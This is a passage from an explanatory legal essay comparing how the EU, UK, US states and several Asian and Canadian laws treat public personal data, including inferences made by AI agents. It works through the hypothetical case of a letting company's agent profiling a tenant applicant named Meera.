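So what happens when a controller works out something that the person never disclosed? The Court had already decided in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data, so an AI agent's opinion of a person should be hers too. Three later rulings bear on sensitive conclusions:

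- In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly, and the Court held that this is enough for Article 9 to apply.
- In 2024 it held that a customer's order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even though the medicine might be for somebody else.
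- In the *Bundeskartellamt* case it added that the prohibition does not depend on whether the information is correct, or on whether the controller was looking for it.

A guess that someone is ill is therefore covered whether or not it is correct. The exception for public data is unlikely to help whoever made the guess, because the person it concerns published only the information behind the guess.

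Taken literally, these rulings have very wide effects. A surname can hint at ethnicity, and a holiday photo in front of a church can hint at religion. Any scrape of the open web contains millions of sensitive items, and the Court also said in *Bundeskartellamt* that a single one brings a whole dataset under the prohibition if the controller collects the data as a block and cannot separate out the sensitive items.

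In *GC and Others* (2019), four people wanted Google to remove links from the results of searches on their names. The Court refused to exempt search engines from Article 9, but held that Article 9 binds them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to check a link when the person asks, but need not inspect the whole web beforehand. The EDPB says that this reasoning can be relevant to training if four conditions hold. The scraping must resemble what a search engine does. Any sensitive data must be incidental and unintended. It must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance how much sensitive data there is, and the developer must do what it can to keep that data from spreading.

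The last condition is demanding because the developer has to filter before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies any, test the model against attempts to extract data, and monitor the model's outputs after release. Unlike a search engine, the developer cannot wait for a request before acting.

The analogy between search engines and AI developers is open to challenge. Both handle more pages than anyone could check, but a search engine links to a page that still exists and can remove the link in seconds. Once a model has been trained on a page, its developer may have no reliable way to remove that information. The EDPB presumably recognizes this difference, which would explain why it asks more of developers and stresses that the ruling is not a general exemption.

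### The Cologne ruling

A German court had already gone further. In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and on their conversations with its chatbot. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction to stop the training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

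The court applied the same three conditions. Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI, and the court saw no equally effective alternative to using large amounts of data. In weighing the interests, it gave weight to Meta's plan to use only posts that search engines could also find. Meta had also told users, taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let people object or make their posts private. The court held that users who posted sensitive data about themselves on a public account had made it public. For other people who appear in the posts, it applied *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition on processing such data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal.

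That is more lenient than the EDPB's later draft, which requires filters from the start. The decision is also a weak precedent, because the court made only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings and did not refer the question to the Court of Justice. It is less useful to developers who scrape other people's websites. It helped Meta's case that it could notify its own users in its apps and give them a form for objecting, and those developers can do neither.

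### Looking someone up at run time

The draft guidelines cover only scraping by private organisations to train generative AI. They leave out public bodies, an organisation's own data, and data brokers who only hold data for others. They also leave out an agent that searches for a person at its user's request. The EDPB mentions web search once, as something that makes a trained model more dangerous to anonymous speakers, but does not say what the person searching must do.

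The GDPR still applies when an agent looks up one person, and the agent's user cannot rely on several of the arguments that help developers who crawl the web. The agent knows who the person is, so its user can often notify her of the lookup. Any sensitive data it finds about her is hard to call incidental, because the agent, unlike a crawler, reads each page for whatever it says about her. But a lookup may involve a dozen pages instead of billions, and the user may have a good reason to look up that particular person, such as checking whether a builder is on an official register.

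Under Opinion 28/2024, a company that runs an agent on someone else's model should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. It is unclear how a small business could do that, since it has only the developer's published documentation.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle part of this in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that legitimate interest can support the development and operation of AI systems. An addition to Article 9 would make an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) notes that Article 88c would cover running AI systems as well as the disputed question of training them. A letting company's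 agent is an AI system in operation, so the article would cover the lookups that the EDPB's draft leaves out.

The proposal has run into difficulty in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 dropped Article 88c, though the headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* proved premature. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a law and economics blog post supporting the reform, complained that the remaining changes had mostly moved into recitals, which guide interpretation but do not bind. In September, thirteen organisations that also supported the reform, mainly business groups from central and eastern Europe, signed a letter published as *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026) by one of them, the Hungarian IT association IVSZ. They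 argued that a recital would let each country interpret the rule differently, and that small firms and startups already face long, costly and uncertain assessments that discourage them from building AI in the EU.

Ireland, which held the Council presidency, brought the article back as Article 88bis in a revised draft. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported objections from several governments in early October. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI breaks with the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies.

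On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position, which includes the article. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text allows companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

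Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Not all three opposed the AI article. Germany had pushed for looser rules, including an exemption from the GDPR for certain companies, non-profits and individuals. Its complaints about the final text were the lack of an impact assessment and, as Cornelißen reports, weak protection for trade secrets.

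The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, calls the result "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the article makes any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including decades-old posts and data about people who never dealt with an AI company. It also argues that the safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already requires them. On Cornelißen's reading, however, the balancing test still applies because it is part of the legitimate interest ground that the article refers to.

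Going by the wording he reports, Cornelißen has the stronger argument, because an article that refers to legitimate interest brings the third condition with it unless it says otherwise. But noyb is right that the right to object would exist anyway, and its wider fear is plausible in a milder form. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns of "creating a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable". A regulator who decided the balance against an AI company would have to explain why, despite an article in the GDPR that names AI as a permitted use, and regulators who are short of staff may prefer easier cases.

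Supporters and critics also disagree about who would gain. Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said that the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. noyb argues that American companies would benefit most, because most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with them. Both could be true, since a clear rule saves a Czech startup some legal fees and also clears the way for Meta to use all the data it already holds.

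The limits of the sensitive data exception may matter more for agents than Article 88bis. IVSZ and the other signatories complained that the exception, in a draft from before Article 88bis was restored, excluded any data provided to a model during deployment. If that wording survived, an agent that feeds web pages to a model while it works probably could not use the exception, and the Court's case law on Article 9 would apply to it in full.

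None of this is law yet. The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. The two members in charge disagree sharply: Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda. Salla believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. Ströbele Romero reports that in October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

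### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and its version has no general exemption for public data either. In December 2024 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded that legitimate interest was the only available basis for training generative AI on scraped personal data, given how developers currently work, and told developers to be much more open about it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since introduced "recognised" legitimate interests, such as responding to emergencies and preventing crime, for which a controller can skip the balancing test. Neither AI training nor checking tenants is on the list, so both still have to meet all three conditions.

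### Meera under the GDPR

Suppose Meera applies for her flat in Lyon under the current law. The company may use the details in her application because she has asked it to consider her for a contract. But it would have to rely on legitimate interest for its agent's search of the open web.

The company has a genuine interest in avoiding tenants who do not pay. The search probably fails on necessity, though, because payslips and a reference from her last landlord would show at least as well whether she is likely to pay, and she would know about them. An agent that collects everything under her name also breaches data minimisation. The company's argument would be stronger if it searched only for court records about unpaid rent, but a court listing would still not show who won, and using it as evidence of late payment would breach the duty of accuracy.

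Meera's clinic post may fall under the exception for data that she made public, if she chose to show it to everyone. The company could then read that she was grateful to a clinic, which has no bearing on her rent. The exception would not let the agent record an illness it inferred from the post, because Meera never published that. The inferred illness is health data even if the agent guessed wrong, and no other exception fits. Asking for her explicit consent would hardly help, since consent that she has to give to get a flat is not freely given.

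The company has an even weaker case for using the neighbour's post than it did in India, where the post was already protected because the company had no suitable legal ground to use it. Meera did not write the post and may not know it exists, and a noise complaint from someone with a grudge is unreliable. Her photo is irrelevant to whether she can pay. The AI Act, a separate EU law, bans untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, but the ban does not cover copying one profile photo.

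The company also had to tell Meera about the search. It has her email address, so it cannot claim that informing her would take disproportionate effort. It should have told her where it looked by the time it sent the rejection. She can demand a copy of the profile with its sources, whereas under the Indian Act she could at best have seen a summary. She can also have the illness and the false payment risk corrected or erased, object to the rest, and complain to the French regulator. Article 22 separately restricts decisions that software makes alone.

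Meera can use her rights only if she learns about the search. If a company breaks the rule requiring it to inform her, she gets an ordinary rejection and has no particular reason to ask what was behind it.

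## The United States: exemptions in state law and the right to collect

In the United States, a company can generally collect whatever it can reach about Meera unless a specific law forbids it, whereas in the EU it needs a legal basis before it collects anything about her. Congress has regulated sectors such as health care and banking but has never passed a general privacy law for companies, so some states have written their own. According to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), supporters of a federal bill counted 22 such states in June.

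For most kinds of data, these state laws don't require companies to get consent before collecting. They give people rights over data that companies already hold, typically to see it, correct it, delete it and stop its sale. The laws also exclude publicly available information from the definition of personal data. Like India's exclusion, this puts public data outside the law's scope, but it removes fewer protections because the state laws don't require consent for most data anyway.

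### California's definition

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 protects all California residents, whom it calls "consumers". It applies to businesses that have annual revenue above about $25 million, that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. It therefore does not apply to a small landlord.

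The full definition appears in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026), a bill that tried to narrow it. Information is "publicly available", and so not personal information, if:

(i) it comes lawfully from the records of a federal, state or local government;

(ii) a business has a "reasonable basis" for thinking that the consumer herself, or widely distributed media, lawfully put it before the general public; or

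(iii) someone the consumer told has made it available, and she had not limited it to a particular audience.

A separate clause exempts truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. Sensitive information, such as data about health or sexual orientation, loses its extra protection once it counts as publicly available.

The exemption for government records used to be narrower. *SB 435* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints the 2018 text, under which a record did not count as public if a business used it for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the government kept it. For example, a court publishes its listings so that people can follow its work, and scoring tenants is arguably a different purpose. The legislature deleted this condition in 2019, before the CCPA came into operation.

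Voters added the other two parts of the exemption in 2020 through Proposition 24, a ballot measure that mostly strengthened the law. One of them covers information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or the media made public. A scraper can reasonably think that the owner of an open profile wanted the public to see it, even if she never looked at her settings. Indian and European lawyers disagree about whether such a person chose to publish, but in California the exemption applies even if the company is reasonably mistaken about what she wanted.

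The part of the exemption that covers recipients doesn't require the recipient to have told the general public. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, argued to the committee that anything a person tells one company is therefore arguably public unless she tells the company to keep it to itself. That reading would remove almost all of the CCPA's protection, because the act gives people rights over the data they hand to companies. A court would probably reject it for that reason, but until one does, a data broker can rely on the text.

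### The attempt to narrow it

Senate Bill 435 would have deleted the provision on recipients and the reference to a business's reasonable belief. In *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2026) recommended that CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, support the bill. She argued that whether someone made information public is a question of fact, and that the existing wording lets a business escape the law by claiming it believed the information was public.

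A coalition of business associations replied that the standard is objective and that companies cannot investigate every disclosure years later. The coalition said that if someone gave her name to a conference for its public list of speakers, the list could stop being public information even though she never objected.

The coalition is right that "reasonable basis" is more demanding than belief. But its speaker example is less worrying than it sounds, because the CCPA does not require consent. If the list became personal information, a company could still copy it, but the speaker would gain the right to see the copy, ask for its deletion and stop its sale. The main dispute is over who bears the consequences of a mistake, and a company that chose to scrape the data is usually better placed to bear them than a person who doesn't know the company exists.

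An earlier version of the bill, which would have kept sensitive information protected even when it was public, failed in the same Assembly committee in 2025. The new version still died when the Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August 2026.

### Faces, and two other states

California's exemption for publicly available information does not cover biometric information that a business collects about a consumer without her knowledge. Biometric information includes physical characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish identity, such as images of a face from which software can extract a faceprint. A profile photo may therefore be public, but a faceprint made by running it through a face-matching system without the person's knowledge is not. The rule dates from the original CCPA. A 2024 amendment made clear that such data can never count as public, according to *California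 Amends Key CCPA Definitions*, a note by the law firm McDermott.

Virginia's law has an exemption similar to California's but doesn't give faces the same protection, because its definition of biometric data excludes photographs and data generated from them. Illinois protects faceprints through a separate biometric statute.

Colorado exempts less. Its law treats government records as public, along with information that a company reasonably believes the consumer herself made available to everyone. It doesn't mention information from the media or from people she has told. If a neighbour writes about Meera on an open forum, the post is hard to fit into Colorado's exemption, whereas a company in Virginia or California could argue that the forum is widely distributed media.

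### Inferences from public records

California is unusual in having an official answer to the question that India's Act leaves open. A member of the state Assembly asked the Attorney General whether a person's right to know what a business has collected about her includes the business's own conclusions about her. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Attorney General Rob Bonta and Deputy Attorney General Susan Duncan Lee answered that it does (Bonta and Lee, 2022).

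The definition of personal information can be read to cover an inference only if a business draws it from information "identified in this subdivision" and uses it to build a profile of someone.

The inference must come from the kinds of information on the statute's list, which ranges from names and property records to online activity. Bonta and Lee find that the list does not distinguish between public and private sources, so it does not matter whether the business got the information from the consumer, a broker or a tax roll.

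The inference must also be used to create a profile, meaning to predict something about the person. A business does this when it concludes from someone's records that she is likely to vote or to miss a payment, but not when it works out a full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it.

A business may therefore have to disclose an inference even if it drew the inference from public records that it need not disclose. Bonta and Lee also reject the argument that a business does not "collect" information that it generates itself. They note that the right covers information collected *about* the consumer, not only *from* her.

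Businesses had worried about trade secrets, which the CCPA does not require them to reveal. But the opinion distinguishes a secret algorithm from its output about one person. A company that withholds an inference must show that the inference itself is a trade secret, and a blanket claim that it is "proprietary" is not enough.

The subdivision that lists the kinds of information also excludes public records from personal information, so a company could object to the opinion by arguing that an inference from public records alone is not drawn from anything "identified" there. Bonta and Lee's reading is still the better one, since the list describes kinds of information and includes property records, which are usually public. But courts do not have to follow an Attorney General's opinion. In 2022 the exemption in force covered only government records. Bonta and Lee considered the amendments in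 Proposition 24, which took effect in 2023, and thought their conclusion would still hold.

The result resembles the reading of India's Act that exempts a post but not a conclusion drawn from it. That reading creates a consent problem in India. California avoids this problem because a company may draw the inference and only has to show it to the person it describes if they ask.

The pages an AI agent reads may be exempt, but its notes on what they imply are not, so a company that deploys one should be able to retrieve those notes. An agent that discards its reasoning after each decision leaves little to disclose, and the opinion doesn't address this case. The 2024 amendment also added AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" to the formats in which personal information can exist. Developers therefore cannot assume that information inside a model has stopped being personal,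 although the exemption for public data still applies to it.

### A federal bill

The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which Representative John Joyce and other House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would replace much of this with a single national law. Its exemption covers government records and information that a business "has reason to believe" is lawfully public through widely distributed media, the consumer, or someone the consumer told, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds this consistent with many state laws. It also notes that under the bill, as under Virginia law, data generated from photographs would not be biometric data even if a company used it to identify someone.

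The bill would override any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this phrase could cover the states' general privacy laws, Illinois' biometric law and California's rules on data brokers. Courts would have to decide state by state which laws survive, and California's privacy law might partly survive because it covers employees and business contacts, whom the bill leaves out. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could enforce the federal law, so California's privacy regulator could not. Enforcers would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before suing.

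The main objection to the bill is that it would pre-empt state law. S&P Global quotes Sara Collins of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, who called the result "a single weak national standard" that states could not supplement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which testified against the bill in June, also wants a federal law, but one with strict data minimisation, stronger protection for sensitive data and robust enforcement.

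Supporters answer that companies cannot reasonably follow 22 different laws. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that small businesses were struggling with the differences, and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the country was "competing with China to innovate". Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that backers present the bill as an American alternative to European regulation.

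The argument from complexity is reasonable for privacy law in general but weaker for public data, because the states' exemptions are already similar. A national definition would mainly remove the few state rules that protect people more, such as California's rule on faceprints and Colorado's narrower exemption. It would also cast doubt on the Attorney General's reading of inferences, which depends on a list in California's statute.

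None of this is likely to happen soon. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed that the bill had gone to two House committees in April and no further. In late September, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported experts' view that the midterm elections and other priorities left little chance of passage this year. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

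### May anyone collect it?

Privacy statutes govern what a company does with data, but its right to collect that data from a website has mostly depended on hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and it lets injured companies sue. Website operators have used it against scrapers by arguing that access against their wishes is unauthorised.

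The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse parts they are allowed to enter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" question. It worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer.

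For public data, this means that a rule allowing access but restricting its purpose can't by itself make that access a federal crime. But the Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too.

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* applied the statute to open web pages. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop, and began blocking its software. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, the second time after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. It reasoned that anyone can open these pages without a password, so LinkedIn's letter could not make visiting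 them "without authorization".

Employees had reason to dislike hiQ's product, because managers could use it to identify those who might be looking for another job. LinkedIn pointed out that more than 50 million members had used a setting that stops the site from announcing changes to their profiles. The court gave this little weight. It doubted that people who make a profile public still expect privacy in it, and it feared that letting LinkedIn decide who could use the data would create an information monopoly. The members were not parties to the case, so no one represented them.

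The ruling was preliminary. The court found only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the statute, and other appeals courts need not agree. The court also noted that websites might bring other claims, including breach of contract. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who set up fake accounts. The parties then settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping.

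In January 2024 the same judge held that Meta's terms did not prevent Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. At least in California, an agent that browses without an account is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that logs in. If an agent does break a site's terms, the claim belongs to the site, so Meera could not sue a letting company whose agent had broken her social network's rules on that ground.

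These cases make it unlikely that reading open pages is hacking, but they don't settle whether the reader may profile the people on those pages, and scrapers sometimes overstate their reach.

### The First Amendment argument

A legislature that restricted such profiling would face a constitutional objection that barely exists in Europe. The First Amendment protects the publication of true facts. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name copied from a police report left in a press room. The argument is that if a state may not easily punish publishing a fact, it may not easily punish collecting or selling it either.

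*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the leading case for that step. Pharmacies sold records of the drugs each doctor prescribed, and companies such as IMS Health turned them into reports that helped drug makers' sales staff pitch to individual doctors. Vermont banned the sale and use of this information for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Court struck down the law 6–3. It stated that creating and disseminating information is speech, and objected that Vermont had singled out marketing as a purpose and drug makers as speakers while letting others use the same records.

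The business coalition relied on *Sorrell* to oppose Senate Bill 435. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that Vermont had discriminated by content and viewpoint, whereas the bill treated all information alike. This answers the viewpoint objection but does not fully address discrimination by content or speaker. A privacy law applies only to information about identifiable people, which a critic can call a distinction based on content. The CCPA also covers large businesses but not non-profits, which looks like a distinction between speakers.

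A better reply is that the Court in *Sorrell* suggested Vermont would have had a stronger case with a more coherent policy that allowed disclosure only in a few justified circumstances, as federal law does for medical records. Another is that a right to see one's own file restricts a company's speech far less than a ban on selling the file. The Court also gave reduced protection to a false credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), because the report had gone to only five subscribers and concerned no public issue. A tenant's score seen by one letting company is much more like that report than like a newspaper article.

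The Supreme Court has not ruled on a general privacy law, and the coalition presented the public data exemption as partly a constitutional requirement. The uncertainty gives legislators who fear losing in court a reason to leave the exemption alone.

### The Delete Act and Daniel's Law

California's Delete Act of 2023 covers data brokers, which collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Residents can make one request on a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, and every registered broker must delete the data it holds on them. Brokers must check the platform at least every 45 days. A 2025 amendment also requires them to disclose when they register whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI.

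The Delete Act strongly limits what anyone can compile about a person from purchased data. But it borrows its definition of personal information from the CCPA, and Mahoney confirms that its rights don't apply to publicly available information. A broker that receives Meera's request must delete the phone number it bought from a shop, but may keep her address if it came from a property register. By Bonta and Lee's reasoning, the broker should also delete an inference about her, though they were writing about the right to know. Senate Bill 435 would have widened the Delete Act by changing the shared definition.

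New Jersey took the opposite approach and restricted public information directly, for a small group of people. In July 2020 a lawyer who had once appeared before Esther Salas, a federal judge, went to her home, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. He had compiled a file on the judge that included her address. Daniel's Law, which the state passed that November, lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and family members who live with them demand that a person or company stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The recipient must comply within ten business days, even if the address is in a public record.

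An amendment in 2023 set damages of at least $1,000 per violation and let people assign their claims. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps people send such requests, took over the claims of about 19,000 people and began suing about 150 businesses in early 2024. The defendants, many of them data brokers, argued that the law punishes true speech. In November 2024 a federal judge declined to dismiss the cases on that ground, interpreting the law to require at least negligence. The brokers appealed, and in 2025 the federal appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what state of mind the law requires.

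That court had meanwhile decided a harder case. Charles Kratovil, a journalist, had found that New Brunswick's police director was registered to vote in Cape May, about two hours' drive away, and got the exact address through a public records request. After he named the street at a council meeting, he received a demand under Daniel's Law. In June 2025 the court ruled unanimously against him, holding that he could report the newsworthy fact that the director lived in Cape May, but that the state could penalise him for publishing the street address.

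The ruling shows that a limit on disclosing public facts can survive the First Amendment if it protects against a serious danger and restricts very little. It gives little support to general privacy laws, which restrict more and usually prevent less serious harms. Atlas's critics have a point that assigned claims worth $1,000 each give its suits a commercial motive, although few people would sue a data broker on their own.

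An agent can follow the law more easily than a general test of what is public, because a company can keep a list of people who have sent demands and block their addresses from everything the agent discloses. The law restricts disclosure, not collection, so the agent can still read those addresses in a property register and might repeat one in a report if the company's filter fails.

### Meera in California

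Suppose Meera applies for a flat in Sacramento in early 2027, and the letting company is large enough for the CCPA to apply. The company doesn't need a legal basis for its AI agent's search, and it doesn't have to show that the search is necessary. But when it collects her application, it must tell her what kinds of personal information it collects and why.

(a) The clinic post is exempt if the company could reasonably believe that she made it public, and an open account would normally support that belief. This is so even though the post touches on health.

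(b) The court listing is exempt as a government record, and the company's reasons for using it no longer matter.

(c) The neighbour's post may or may not be exempt. Meera did not publish it, and the part of the exemption about recipients fits badly because she disclosed nothing to the neighbour, who only heard noise. The company would have to argue that an open post is widely distributed media. If that argument fails, the post is her personal information and she can ask to see it.

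(d) The photo is exempt unless the agent runs it through face recognition without her knowledge.

California law helps her with the inferred illness and the predicted late payment. Both are part of a profile, so under the Attorney General's opinion the company must show them to her if she asks, even though at least one rests entirely on public sources. She can also have them corrected. Until the end of 2026, her right to delete covers only what a business collected from her directly, which would exclude a conclusion the agent reached itself. CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that Senate Bill 923 extends the right to all non-exempt information collected about her. The bill became law in September, and according to *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026), on the blog of the compliance company Sourcepoint, it takes effect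 on 1 January 2027.

Separate rules cover her rejection. From the same date, regulations that CalPrivacy adopted in 2025 apply to businesses that let software largely replace human judgement in housing decisions. Such a business must notify applicants beforehand, explain the outcome on request, and let them opt out or appeal to a person. The regulations apply to systems that process personal information, so an agent that used only exempt public data might fall outside them. This agent also read her application form, so the regulations cover it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on reports about consumers, may add further duties.

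If the company ignores her, she can complain to CalPrivacy or the Attorney General but cannot sue under the CCPA, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. If she had applied in a state without a general privacy law, she would have no general right to see the profile.

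## Singapore, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea: exemptions with conditions

India and California take most public data out of their privacy laws, and the EU has no general exemption for it. The laws of Singapore, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea fall in between. They apply to public data but let companies use some of it without consent under certain conditions. Several strict-sounding conditions hardly affect an agent that looks up one person, while some of the vaguest affect it a lot.

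### Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets an organisation collect, use and disclose publicly available personal data without consent. The definition, which the compliance company Proteus Cyber reprints in *Division 1*, covers data that is "generally available to the public" and data that others can observe "by reasonably expected means" when someone appears at a place or event open to the public. For instance, a woman at a street festival should expect other visitors to photograph the crowd, but not to record her conversation with a hidden microphone.

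The test's weakness is that expectations follow practice. If event organisers routinely use face recognition, it arguably becomes a reasonably expected means, and visitors lose protection without any change in the law.

Singapore's regulator has addressed the use of deleted posts, which India has not yet done. Its guidelines let an organisation keep using data that was public when collected, even if the person has since hidden it, because constantly rechecking every item would be too burdensome. A scraper that copied a post before it was deleted can therefore continue to use the copy.

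The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Report on Limits of “Consent” in Singapore's Data Protection Law* explains that an organisation may use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even when it does not need consent. The organisation must also make a reasonable effort to ensure that data is accurate if it is likely to use it to make a decision about the person.

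But the Act relaxes its rules for "evaluative purposes", which include judging whether someone is suitable to be awarded a contract. An organisation does not need consent for data necessary for such a purpose, whether or not the data is public. It also does not have to show the person opinions that it keeps solely for that purpose. A tenancy is a contract, so a letting company could argue that its agent's notes on an applicant are opinions of this kind.

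### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law, which Clym's *The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA)* (2000) reproduces, waives consent only for public information that also appears on an official list. Justice Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2000) has five entries:

- telephone directories, if subscribers can refuse a listing;
- professional and business directories;
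- registries that a law opens to the public;
- publicly available records of courts and tribunals;
- publications such as magazines, books and newspapers, if the person provided the information.

If the information comes from a business directory, registry or court record, the company's use of it must also relate directly to the purpose for which it appears there. A supplier can use a dentist's entry in a professional directory to contact her about dental equipment, but not to estimate how much she could pay for a house.

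The Federal Court applied this purpose rule in 2017 to Globe24h, a Romanian website that copied Canadian court and tribunal decisions and charged people to have them removed quickly. Anyone could already read the decisions on a Canadian legal site, but that site kept search engines from indexing them. Globe24h allowed indexing, so the decisions came up when someone searched for a name. The Court held that republishing them this way did not relate directly to the purpose of publishing decisions, which is to open the courts to scrutiny, so the ruling in effect protected information that was public but hard to find.

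Social media does not fit the list well. In 2018 the federal Privacy Commissioner found that the Facebook profiles of millions of Canadians, which a New Zealand company had copied, were not publicly available within the meaning of the regulations. This was partly because users keep some control over their profiles, which they would lose if any company could treat them like a published book.

A closed list suits software because a company can tell its agent which kinds of source to open, but it also goes out of date. The government wrote this one in December 2000, before Facebook existed, and it leaves out much that people now publish on purpose. In 2025 an Alberta court held that a similar list in that province's law restricted free expression too much. The federal list was still in force in May 2026. Bill C-27, which would have replaced the Act but still relied on a list, lapsed when the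 parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Even for listed sources, Canada applies the same reasonable-person test to a company's purposes as Singapore does.

### China

Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lists when a company does not need consent. In DigiChina's *Translation*, one such case is handling information that people have disclosed themselves, or that is "otherwise already lawfully disclosed", if the handling stays "within a reasonable scope". The second category can include what a neighbour writes about someone, if the neighbour was entitled to publish it. India's exclusion does not cover such information.

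Article 27 also lets the person expressly refuse, and it requires the company to get her consent if its use of the information has a major effect on her rights and interests.

The law does not define "reasonable scope". A 2020 draft required any use to match the purpose for which the information had become public, much as Canada does for court records. The final text dropped this requirement, which makes it easier for companies to use old data for new purposes.

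The right to refuse may also be weaker than it looks. Before the law took effect, people sued two companies that had copied published court judgments into searchable databases. A court in Suzhou held that one company had to remove a judgment once the person named in it objected. A court in Beijing ruled for the other company, giving more weight to the public interest in open judgments. Article 27 seems to favour the Suzhou approach, but a company might still argue that the public interest in a court record outweighs the objections of the people named in it.

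Other duties apply specifically to software. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can reject a decision made by automated means alone. Since January 2025, network data regulations have also required companies to delete or anonymise personal information that automated collection unavoidably picks up, if it is unnecessary or was collected without legally required consent.

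### Japan

In Japan, most public data needs no exemption. Companies can generally collect and use personal information without consent if they specify their purpose and notify people of it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). The *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2003) lets them give this notice by publishing the purpose, though few people will read it. They must keep to that purpose and must not use the information in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts.

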